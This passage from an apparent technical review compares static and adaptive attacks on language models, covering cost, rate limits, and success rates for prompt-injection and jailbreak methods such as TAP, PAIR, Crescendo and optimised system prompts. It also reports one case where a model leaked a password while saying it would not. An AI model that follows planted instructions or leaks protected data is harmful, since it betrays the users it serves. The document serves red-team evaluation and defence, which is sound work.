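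Static runs also contain repeated input, since every target call begins with the same system prompt and every judge call with the same scoring instructions. If 2,400 of the 2,900 input tokens for the target and judge are the same each time, caching them as well would cut the static bill to $1.99 and the adaptive bill to $16.84. Both are less than half of the original amounts, but the adaptive run would still cost 8.5 times as much as the static run.

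Trimming the history can reduce the savings from caching. Once the software deletes the oldest exchange, only the instructions still match the start of the previous input, so the remaining history is charged at full price. Trimming is still cheaper at these sizes. If the software keeps only the last exchange and caches only the instructions, 20 steps need the equivalent of 12,400 tokens, compared with 20,950 for the full cached history. But caching narrows the gap from 85,500 tokens to 8,550, so a tester can keep the full history at little extra cost.

 

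### Waiting time and rate limits

Adaptive runs also take longer, because each step has to wait for the one before. Suppose every call takes five seconds. A static run could send all 500 prompts at once and then judge all the replies, finishing in about ten seconds. A 20-step adaptive run makes 60 calls in sequence and takes five minutes, even if the tester attacks all 100 goals at the same time.

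Elapsed time depends more on how many steps must run in sequence than on the total number of calls. Mehrotra and colleagues note that TAP can process the prompts within a round in parallel. At five seconds per stage, ten rounds of four stages would take 200 seconds, although TAP might make 1,360 calls in that time. PAIR's 30 streams of three steps each would take 45 seconds if they all ran in parallel.

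Running streams in parallel makes early stopping less effective. For example, 30 parallel streams send 30 prompts before the first verdict arrives, even if the first prompt would have been enough.

Companies limit how many requests and tokens a customer can send per minute. If one account handled all three roles and allowed 100 calls a minute, the static run would take 10 minutes and the adaptive runs about 35 and 56. A limit on tokens would slow the adaptive runs further, because the attacker's calls get longer.

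Anthropic's batch service charges half price for requests that don't need an immediate response. This suits a static run, which needs only one batch for the target and another for the judge. At a similar discount, the static bill in the example would fall from $4.15 to about $2.08. An adaptive run would need up to 60 batches in sequence. If each took an hour, the test could last two and a half days.

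### What falling prices change

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with a language model has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. For example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about $0.30 a question in January 2025, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the cost of a similar score in mid-2026 at $0.0004 a question.

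If all prices fall by the same factor, both runs cost less but the ratio between their costs stays the same. If every price in the example fell by a factor of 13, the static run would cost 32 cents and the larger adaptive run $3.23, still 10.1 times as much. The difference would shrink from $37.84 to $2.91, so a tester with a fixed number of goals would have less reason to avoid the adaptive run. A tester with a fixed budget could buy 13 times as many calls, but the adaptive run would still use as much of that budget as 10.1 static runs.

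Prices don't all move together, though. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold. A tester has to pay the current price for the target, because it is the product under test, but can look for a cheaper attacker and judge. If the target became more expensive while the attacker and judge became cheaper, the ratio in the 10% case would move from 10.1 towards 3.7, which is the ratio of the number of steps.

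An attacker of fixed ability may not stay useful for long. Panfilov and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on the gap between the attacker's ability and the target's. A tester who keeps the same attacker will pay less to run it each year, but it will find fewer of the failures in each new target.

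## What adaptive attacks find that fixed prompts miss

Adaptive probes usually find more failures than static probes on the same target, and often many more. It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from adapting to the target's replies, because adaptive attacks usually also make more attempts and may use better-written prompts.

### Twelve defences retested

The widest gaps come from Nasr and colleagues, who tested eight of their 12 defences on AgentDojo. In this benchmark, a model uses tools such as email to carry out a user's task, and an attacker has planted instructions in the text it reads. The static probe was a single template that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive probe was a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote injections in batches of eight, based on earlier injections, the target's output and a critic model's score. The search could query the target up to 800 times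 for each of 80 test cases.

Two of the defences rely on prompting. Spotlighting puts markers around text to show the model which parts to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. A third defence, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the static benchmark, and the search reached 96%.

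The results vary a lot with the model behind the defence. Each cell below shows the template's success rate, followed by the search's.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
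| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

The 1% figure comes from adding Spotlighting to a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so the static test alone showed that the defence barely helped.

The static template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any of the defences made a difference. The search succeeded in 75% of cases against the undefended model and 47% with Spotlighting, which suggests that Spotlighting gives the model some protection. Nasr and colleagues ran the search only once per case and warn that its results vary widely between runs, so the size of that benefit is uncertain.

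On HarmBench, a reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of goals against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised protective prompt. It succeeded on every goal against Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains the model on examples of attacks.

These rates aren't a ranking of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack they thought most likely to beat each one and mostly kept the benchmark its developers had used. They also assumed ample computing power and gave their reinforcement-learning attacker the methods section of the paper describing the defence.

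The AgentDojo comparison also compares one saved prompt with up to 800 tailored ones, though most successes needed far fewer. Against Gemini with Spotlighting, the median successful search took 14 queries, less than two full batches, so the attacker had probably seen the results of only one earlier batch by then.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. On 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted, the search broke 69%. The participants together broke all of them, with a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it. Three participants tried all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

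### Failures that appear in later rounds

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how the success rate grows as an attack continues. In each of their 21 scenarios, a model does a job, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets, while the attacker controls part of the text it reads. A program checks the output for a specific violation, such as a leaked password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models five times per scenario, for 945 runs in total. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see all the earlier ones, while the target saw only the current round.

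| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising at round 15, the limit Jain and colleagues set to save compute. They calculated the earlier rows by cutting the same transcripts short, so the first row doesn't come from a separate static test. An attacker told it has 15 rounds may use the first to explore, and might do better in that round if it were the only one.

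The attackers succeeded 3 times in round 1 and 32 times in rounds 2 and 3 combined. If their odds had stayed the same as in round 1, they would have succeeded about six times in the later rounds, which suggests that more than luck is involved. But that estimate is based on only three successes, and the attackers may also have done better in later rounds because they knew what they had already tried.

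The later rounds also showed that each model had its own weak points. Jain and colleagues repeated two of the scenarios with 60 runs per model. In one, a coding assistant had to protect a secret from another user's session. Opus leaked it in 30 runs, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. In the other, the model had to decide whether to accept a conference paper whose scores were too low. Gemini accepted it because of forged scores in 26 runs, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Opus in none.

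In one of the Opus transcripts, the model wrote that it couldn't share credentials from another user's session, then printed the password while explaining how to encode it.

The number of successes depends on the checking rule. The main rule counted 108 of the 945 runs as successes, while a broader one, which checks for protected information anywhere in the output, counted 152. Some of the additional cases were refusals that repeated the attacker's text, so the broader count isn't necessarily more accurate.

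#### Replaying the successful attacks

Jain and colleagues tested whether successful sequences from an adaptive attack could be reused. They replayed 62 such sequences three times each against every target. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had originally worked on, but in only 12% of trials on the other two models.

Attack sequences also transferred much more often from GPT-5.4 to Gemini than the other way. Sequences that had succeeded against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had succeeded against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. This may be because GPT-5.4 is harder to attack in those scenarios, so an attack that works on it is more likely to work on other models. The two groups of sequences also came from different mixtures of scenarios, which could account for some of the difference.

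Other researchers found even less transfer between two small open models. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* reports that only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen model worked when replayed once on a Llama model behind the same defence. A new model can therefore withstand nearly all the saved attacks and still be easy to break with new ones.

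### When static scores rank defences wrongly

The same study compared defences on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 HarmBench goals. The static test sent each benchmark prompt once. In the adaptive test, Mistral 7B wrote its own prompts and had up to ten attempts per goal. A single classifier judged every reply.

The experimenters ran both tests on spotlighting, on a self-reminder (a note after the user's message that tells the model to decline harmful requests), and on a layered defence. The layered defence combines spotlighting, a safety reminder and an output check. For the check, the target reviews its own reply in a separate context, and the software replaces the reply with a refusal if the target classifies it as harmful.

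| Defence | Qwen, static | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, static | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the static test showed no clear difference between spotlighting and the self-reminder. Under adaptive attack, spotlighting failed on almost twice as many goals as the self-reminder, so a developer who chose the defence with the lower static score would have picked the weaker one. *A Layered Input-Output Defense* suggests that an attacker with several attempts can argue a model out of treating text as only data, whereas a plain statement of a safety duty gives the attacker less to argue with. This explanation is a guess, and the two defences' results stayed close on Qwen.

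The static test did correctly rank the layered defence strongest and no defence weakest on both models, though on Llama the layered defence's lead over the self-reminder under adaptive attack could be due to chance.

The choice of prompt catalogue can matter as much as the choice between static and adaptive attacks. The experimenters first tried AdvBench and JailbreakBench, but dropped them because the undefended models failed on only 0.7% and 2.2% of the prompts. On HarmBench, undefended Qwen failed on 34%. Changing the catalogue raised Qwen's static failure rate by about as much as the adaptive attacker did afterwards. Someone who had tested only with AdvBench might have attributed the whole gap between static and adaptive results to adaptation.

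### Prompts that work better without feedback

Some of the apparent benefit of adapting comes from having a model write the prompts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* compares TAP with two static methods on the same 7,826 harmful requests. One applies six fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or placing it in a role-play template. The other, PAP, uses a model to rewrite the request persuasively but doesn't use the target's replies.

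| Attack | Reads replies | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| PAP | No | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| TAP | Yes | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The top row slightly understates how well the fixed disguises worked, because it counts all six attempts at each request separately. They succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8. Even if each success involved a different request, they succeeded on only 1.0% of requests, far below TAP's 8.5%.

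The comparison with PAP is more revealing. On Fable 5.1, PAP's success rate came within about a percentage point of TAP's, even though TAP could revise its prompts over three rounds. Most of the difference between an old template and an adaptive attack could therefore come from better writing on that model. On Fable 5, TAP succeeded about 12 times as often as PAP, so persuasive wording alone achieved very little. TAP's extra success there could come from feedback or extra attempts, and Franco didn't run a version that would separate the two.

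*When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026) used three optimisers from DSPy, a toolkit developers normally use to make models better at ordinary tasks, to make a model's replies more dangerous. GPT-5.1 rated each reply from 0 (safe) to 1 (actively dangerous). The optimisers used these ratings to revise a single system prompt, aiming to raise the average rating on 150 questions from two safety benchmarks.

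With the most effective optimiser, the mean danger score rose from 0.09 to 0.79 for Qwen 3 8B and from 0.05 to 0.35 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score had less room to rise because it started at 0.65, and it ended at 0.77.

These scores measure average severity, so they aren't attack success rates. The baseline was also weak, since it combined the benchmarks' plain questions with a one-line system prompt and included no known jailbreaks. A catalogue of saved attacks might have closed part of the gap. The same judge guided the search and supplied the final scores, and Shamsi and colleagues checked only 25 of its ratings by hand.

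Ordinary users of a commercial chatbot usually can't change its system prompt, so this result matters more for open models and for companies that build on somebody else's model.

An experimenter could measure what the judge's scores contributed by having a model write the same number of system prompts without seeing any ratings, then comparing the best prompt from each set. Shamsi and colleagues didn't include that test.

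### When fixed prompts find more

In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 commercial models and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all 15. They found gaps in both directions between the single-prompt and multi-turn results. Results for five of the models show the range of these gaps.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Difference, in points |
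|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |

A tester who used only the multi-turn attacks would have estimated Nova Lite's failure rate at less than half the rate found with single prompts.

This comparison of single-message and multi-turn attacks doesn't isolate the effect of adapting. The multi-turn attacker could react to replies, but it also held a conversation and used different strategies from the single prompts. Cisco's team chose some of those prompts for their known high success rates. The Nova models may be especially vulnerable to a few of them, and an attacker that starts from scratch won't necessarily find the same technique.

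Cisco calculated its multi-turn rate per attempt, with about 4.8 attempts per conversation, while most of the other studies calculated theirs per goal. Extra attempts therefore don't automatically raise Cisco's rate.

A continuing conversation can also make an attack harder. Jain and colleagues ran a separate experiment on three scenarios, with Opus as the attacker and 54 runs in each condition. When each round began a new conversation with the target, the attacker succeeded in 57% of runs. When the conversation continued across rounds, the same attacker instructions succeeded in 31%. Instructions written for a continuing conversation succeeded in 15%.

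A target may become more careful after seeing a series of suspicious requests, which could help explain why the Nova models did better over several turns. Conley and Chang's data don't allow a test of this explanation, and the large positive gaps for Gemini 3 Pro and others show that it doesn't hold for every model.

### More attempts or better-informed ones

Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models, report some attack success rates by number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

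It is tempting to credit a rise like that to an attacker that learns. But if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 38% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ = 0.38

That is slightly more than the measured 33.6%, so repetition alone could account for the whole rise up to ten attempts. The same formula gives 99% for 100 attempts, well above the measured 63%, presumably because some test cases are much harder than others. A curve of this shape can't show whether reading the replies helped.

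The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

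VentureBeat reports that Shade, an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan, succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. The difference between the coding results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 does not establish that Opus 4.8 is weaker, because it may come from the attacker or the test cases.

Later figures are much lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. If the browser scenarios were independent, the 95% upper bound on their attack success rate would be about 2.3%, but only for the attacks in that test.

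#### Hiding the replies

An experimenter can separate the effect of feedback from the effect of repeated attempts by giving the same attacker the same number of attempts but hiding the target's replies. *A Layered Input-Output Defense* includes this control for Qwen on a random sample of 100 goals. The blind attacker learned only that each attempt had failed.

| Defence | One fixed prompt | Ten attempts, replies hidden | Ten attempts, replies visible |
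|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 70% | 72% |
| Layered | 11% | 41% | 48% |

Without a defence, the full adaptive attack beat the fixed prompts by 39 percentage points. The blind attack, which was in effect a static probe with early stopping, beat them by 37. With the layered defence, the full attack's lead over the fixed prompts was 37 points and the blind attack's was 30.

The increase in success rate came from the attacker's later attempts. Its first attempts succeeded about as often as the benchmark's own prompts, and the two rates were within 7 percentage points of each other in all eight combinations of model and defence in the full study. Better-written prompts at the start therefore can't explain much of the increase.

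The control doesn't prove that feedback is worthless, even on Qwen. Repeating the adaptive attack with a new random seed changed the outcome for about a quarter of the goals, though the totals stayed the same. With that much random variation, two equally good attacks on 100 goals could easily differ by up to ten points. The 7-point advantage under the layered defence could therefore be chance, or the real effect of feedback could be somewhat larger.

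Jain and colleagues ran a similar control and got almost the opposite result. On three scenarios, an attacker with access to its earlier attempts and the target's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs. An attacker without access to either never succeeded, although it also had 15 attempts per run. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Qwen's blind attacker could not see the target's replies but presumably still saw its own earlier prompts, so it could avoid repeating itself. The control attacker in *Adaptive Adversaries* saw neither, and may have sent 15 versions of much the same idea. Some of the 13 successes may therefore have come from varying the prompts rather than from using the target's replies.

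The targets also differed in how often they failed at first. Undefended Qwen failed on a third of the goals at the first attempt, so a few more tries were bound to succeed on many of the rest. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had no failures in the first round of the main experiment. Repeating a prompt that almost never works gains little, and an attacker facing a strong model may need to find out why the model refused.

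The attacker's ability probably matters too, since a capable attacker may be able to use information that a weaker one fails to use. Mistral 7B is a small, old model, and it saw only the first 500 characters of each reply. Under the layered defence, the software had replaced many of those replies with refusals, which would give even a good attacker little to work with. In the other control, Opus had 11 successes in 18 runs and GPT-5.4 had two in 18.

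An experiment could settle this by running three versions of one attacker against the same target, all with the same number of attempts:

1. The attacker sees nothing from earlier attempts.
2. The attacker sees its own earlier prompts.
3. The attacker sees its earlier prompts and the target's replies.

Comparing versions 1 and 2 would measure the value of avoiding repetition, and comparing versions 2 and 3 would measure the value of feedback. Neither study ran all three. The test would also need more goals than the Qwen control had. If about a quarter of the outcomes change at random between runs, it would need roughly 400 goals to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 7-point effect.

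## Comparing the two at equal cost

An adaptive attack costs more than a static one with the same number of attempts, because it also requires running an attacker model. In the 100-goal example, the adaptive run against the more resistant target averaged 18.6 steps per goal and cost $41.99. The same money would pay for about 50 saved prompts per goal. To find out which probe gives better results for the money, a tester would have to compare the adaptive run with those 50 prompts per goal. Published studies rarely make this kind of comparison. Most run each attack at its usual settings and compare the success rates.

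Two attacks can have different success rates because one had a single try and the other had twenty, or because one was tested on easier goals or scored by a more lenient judge. None of these differences is evidence that one attack is better.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons don't support the conclusions people draw from them. Their argument has four steps:

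1. Someone who calls one attack better than another, or one model safer, is making a claim that goes beyond the particular attempts in the test.
2. The measured success rate is therefore an estimate of something else, an underlying probability of success.
3. That probability depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues, and the conditions of the attack, including the number of tries.
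4. Two measured rates can support the claim if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test measures its own probability accurately.

They call the two conditions in step 4 conceptual coherence and measurement validity. A drug trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, no matter how many patients took part.

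The argument applies only to tests that produce a number for comparison. A red team that wants an example of a failure can ignore the argument, because one leaked discount code proves that the shop assistant can leak it.

Compared attacks can differ greatly in how many tries they get. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported 89% success on Llama 2 13B for its own method, which varies the target's sampling settings, and 31% for GCG. The new method drew 392 replies to each request and a scoring model picked the most promising one, while GCG got a single reply. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. The 58-point gap is therefore very weak evidence about which method is better.

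They also tried repeating the same request. They took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and drew 50 replies to each from Llama 2 7B at a very high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original comparison had reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either, but a new attack that uses many tries should at least beat repetition. Repetition needs no attacker model, so it is an obvious baseline for an adaptive probe.

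A reader can't fix this problem afterwards by converting a one-try rate into a many-try rate. Two targets could each fail on 20% of single tries, one because it always fails on 20 goals out of 100 and never on the rest, and the other because it has a 20% chance of failing on each try at any goal. After 20 independent tries per goal, the attack success rate would still be 20% for the first target but 99% for the second. A reader would need a record of every attempt to tell the two targets apart.

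The goals need checking too. Ten of the same 160 requests concerned political activities. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, complying with only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The adult-content requests included one for tips on using dating apps. A high success rate on requests like these doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

Even with the same goals and the same number of tries, a judge can distort the comparison if it makes different errors on different replies:

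measured rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose two targets both have a true failure rate of 50%. On the first target's replies, the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies. On the second target's replies, it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies. The judge is right 80% of the time on both targets, but the measured failure rate is 46% for the first and 60% for the second.

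A judge's error rate can differ between two attacks on the same target. An adaptive attacker tends to push replies towards the borderline cases that judges get wrong, so using the same judge for both probes doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The tester has to check a sample of verdicts from each probe separately.

Changing the judge can reverse how two models rank. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that a rule-based judge scored as succeeding on 24% of goals against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge scored the same attack as succeeding on 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet.

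### Which cost to hold equal

A fair comparison also needs a unit of cost, and researchers disagree about which one to use. The simplest is the number of calls to the target. *Fair ASR* (2026) compares attacks on that basis. It argues against using total compute because that combines resources with different practical limits, and because outsiders generally can't determine how much compute a closed model uses.

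Counting only target calls favours adaptive attacks, though, because it leaves out the attacker model's computation, which counting tokens includes. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) plots success against the average number of tokens used and finds that PAIR scores high but uses far more tokens than several methods with competitive success rates. The experimenters ran each attack at the settings in its original paper, so the plot doesn't show how PAIR would have done with fewer tokens.

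Tokens aren't equally expensive either, since a large model does more work for each one. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count floating-point operations, the individual sums a chip performs. Processing text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

A target model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion operations to write a 250-token reply. One call to a 7-billion-parameter attacker that reads and writes a total of 1,000 tokens takes 14 trillion, over three times as many.

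### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a template attack named JailBroken with PAIR on nine small open models. At each step, JailBroken applies a randomly chosen template from a set of eight to the original request. It stops when one works, so it is static with early stopping. Its cost per step is:

template step = 2 × target parameters × reply tokens + 2 × judge parameters × judge tokens

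PAIR pays the same and adds the attacker:

PAIR step = template step + 2 × attacker parameters × attacker tokens

The first formula counts the tokens in the target's reply but not those in the prompt it receives, so it slightly understates how many tokens long templates use.

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran both attacks with ten random seeds on 200 HarmBench goals and 100 JailbreakBench goals. Qwen2.5-7B generated the attacks and Llama 3.1 8B judged the replies. Their version of PAIR is simpler than the original. It runs one chain of up to ten steps, starting with the plain request, and the attacker model receives only the last prompt, the reply and a yes-or-no verdict.

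They then drew a risk-compute curve for each attack and target. For each step limit, the curve plots the share of goals the attack has achieved against the average compute used per goal. Suppose each step uses 10 units, and the attack succeeds on 30 of 100 goals at step 1 and another 20 at step 2. A one-step limit gives 30% success at 10 units per goal, and a two-step limit gives 50% at an average of 17, because only the remaining 70 goals take a second step.

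The table gives the compute, in trillions of operations per goal, that each attack needed to reach a 50% success rate on HarmBench, and each attack's success rate after ten steps. The Tulu3 models are one 8-billion-parameter model at four stages of training.

| Target | Templates, to reach 50% | PAIR, to reach 50% | Templates, ten steps | PAIR, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 Base | 9.2 | 11.2 | 100% | 100% |
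| Tulu3 SFT | 52.4 | Never | 50% | 42% |
| Tulu3 DPO | 40.9 | 79.9 | 67% | 75% |
| Tulu3 RLVR | 25.7 | 72.4 | 90% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 | 15.5 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.4 | 33.9 | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 | 38.9 | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | 86% | 98% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 24.5 | 44.8 | 83% | 75% |

Templates reached 50% with less compute on every model. Where both attacks reached 50%, PAIR needed between 1.2 and 2.8 times as much compute. Templates also led on all nine models on JailbreakBench, but this isn't a fully independent check because some of JailbreakBench's goals come from HarmBench.

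After ten steps on Tulu3 RLVR, templates had succeeded on 90% of the goals and PAIR on 79%. On Qwen3-4B, PAIR had succeeded on 98% and templates on 86%, although templates needed about a third less compute to succeed on half the goals.

PAIR used more computing per step than the template attack, so giving each ten steps didn't give them equal computing. With the same computing as PAIR, the template attack could have run for more steps. It has only eight templates, so it would mostly have repeated them, but repetition can work. In one published log, a template that asked for bullet points failed at step 2 and succeeded at step 10.

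The last two rows of the table show what a tester might miss by running only one kind of attack. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training by reinforcement learning. The training cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75%, but the templates' rate fell only from 86% to 83%, and the rate for GCG, the gradient-based attack, rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used natural-language attacks and didn't prepare the model for GCG's strings of odd tokens.

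#### Does the total include the judge?

The published totals are inconsistent with the stated length of the judge's input. Ehghaghi and colleagues report 1,800 to 2,200 tokens per judge call. At that length, one call to an 8-billion-parameter judge would take 29 to 35 trillion operations, more than the template total for seven of the nine models.

Leaving out the judge doesn't match the published 8.2 trillion operations either. A reply from the smallest target takes at most about 0.3 trillion, so ten take roughly 3 trillion. A judge call of 400 to 500 tokens would match the published figure. The software also cuts the request to 1,000 characters and the reply to 1,500 before sending them to the judge, which makes 1,800 tokens hard to reach. The stated lengths of 1,800 to 2,200 may be in characters, since that many characters is about 450 to 550 tokens.

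Both attacks use the same amount of judging per step, so the longer the judge's input, the less PAIR's attacker call matters and the closer the comparison comes to counting steps. On a model where PAIR needed fewer steps to reach 50%, a much longer judge call could reverse the result.

The length of the judge's input also affects the dollar comparison. Reducing it from 2,000 tokens to 500 lowers the cost of each judge call in the dollar example from about $0.0045 to about $0.0015. Both runs then cost less, but the larger adaptive run costs 13.7 times as much as the static one, up from 10.1 times.

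#### How far the result extends

The judge also creates a problem for PAIR's success rates because it is given the attacker's rewritten prompt, not the original goal, and can't detect when the two no longer match. In the sample PAIR success that Ehghaghi and colleagues print, the goal was to download pirated files without getting caught. By step 10, the prompt had become a request for help setting up a torrent program to share open-source software. The target gave a harmless answer, but the judge labelled it unsafe and counted the attack as a success. Nobody has counted how often this happened, but correcting these errors would lower PAIR's scores.

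All the targets were small, none with more than 8 billion parameters, and the attacker was no stronger than several of them. A better attacker might need fewer steps, though each step would cost more if the model were larger. The best-defended commercial models are also harder to break. In Franco's tests on Opus 4.8, neither the fixed disguises nor TAP came anywhere near 50%. The equal-cost comparison is good evidence that templates are the cheaper way to find a weak model's easy failures, but it doesn't show whether the same is true for a strong model's rare failures.

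### A common budget and common judges

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested how much an attack's reputation depends on the conditions its inventors chose. They rebuilt five adaptive multi-turn attacks in one framework and ran them on 159 HarmBench goals. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the conversation so far. The other three plan their messages in advance but revise them or backtrack when the target resists.

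Under the original settings, an attack could have up to 50 interactions with the target. The common budget allowed ten, with no more than three retries per turn and no restarts. In a separate change, Zhang and colleagues replaced each attack's own judge with a rule that three judges must all agree. The results for GPT-5 show the effect of each change:

| Attack | Own budget, own judge | Common budget, own judge | Own budget, three judges | Common budget, three judges |
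|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Giving the attacks the same budget changed their ranking only slightly: Foot-In-The-Door overtook Chain of Attack, and Crescendo rose from last to fourth. When they also had the same judges, Foot-In-The-Door fell to last and Crescendo rose to second. Foot-In-The-Door's success rate fell from 71.1% to 12.0% when only the judging changed, so most of its apparent strength came from a lenient judge.

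The budget still had a large effect on some attacks. With a smaller budget, ActorBreaker's success rate fell by 20 to 36 percentage points across the four targets, while Crescendo's never fell by more than about three. On GPT-4o, Crescendo's success rate rose by five points, probably because of random variation between runs, so other gaps of about that size may not be meaningful either.

With both conditions equal, Crescendo came first on GPT-4o and two Llama models, and X-Teaming came first on GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues point out that these are the two attacks that write each message in response to the conversation. They also found that Crescendo's success fell substantially when they replaced its message writer with another attack's. This suggests that reading the replies helps, but the message writers also differ in their instructions, so the swap doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

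The common budget counts only interactions with the target. X-Teaming also uses several models to plan and improve its attacks, and calls to those models don't count towards the ten interactions. A tester who pays for every call might rank the attacks differently again.

### Discounting slow successes

Another approach is to keep the success rate but give less credit for a success that took many steps. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, do this because each extra call to the target gives the company that runs it another chance to notice the attack. They score each goal as:

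score = max(0, S − c × (K/N)²)

Here S is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, K is the number of target calls after the first, and N is the most extra calls allowed. The constant c sets the size of the penalty, and Menon and Cheng use 0.2. With that value, a success on the first call scores 1, one that uses half the extra calls scores 0.95, and one that uses them all scores 0.8. The final score is the average over all goals.

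One study compared PAIR, with 20 steps, against PAP's persuasive rewriting, which sends each request only once. It tested both on three old open models, using the 100 JailbreakBench goals.

| Target | PAIR, success rate | PAIR, discounted | PAP, either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 17% | 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 31% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
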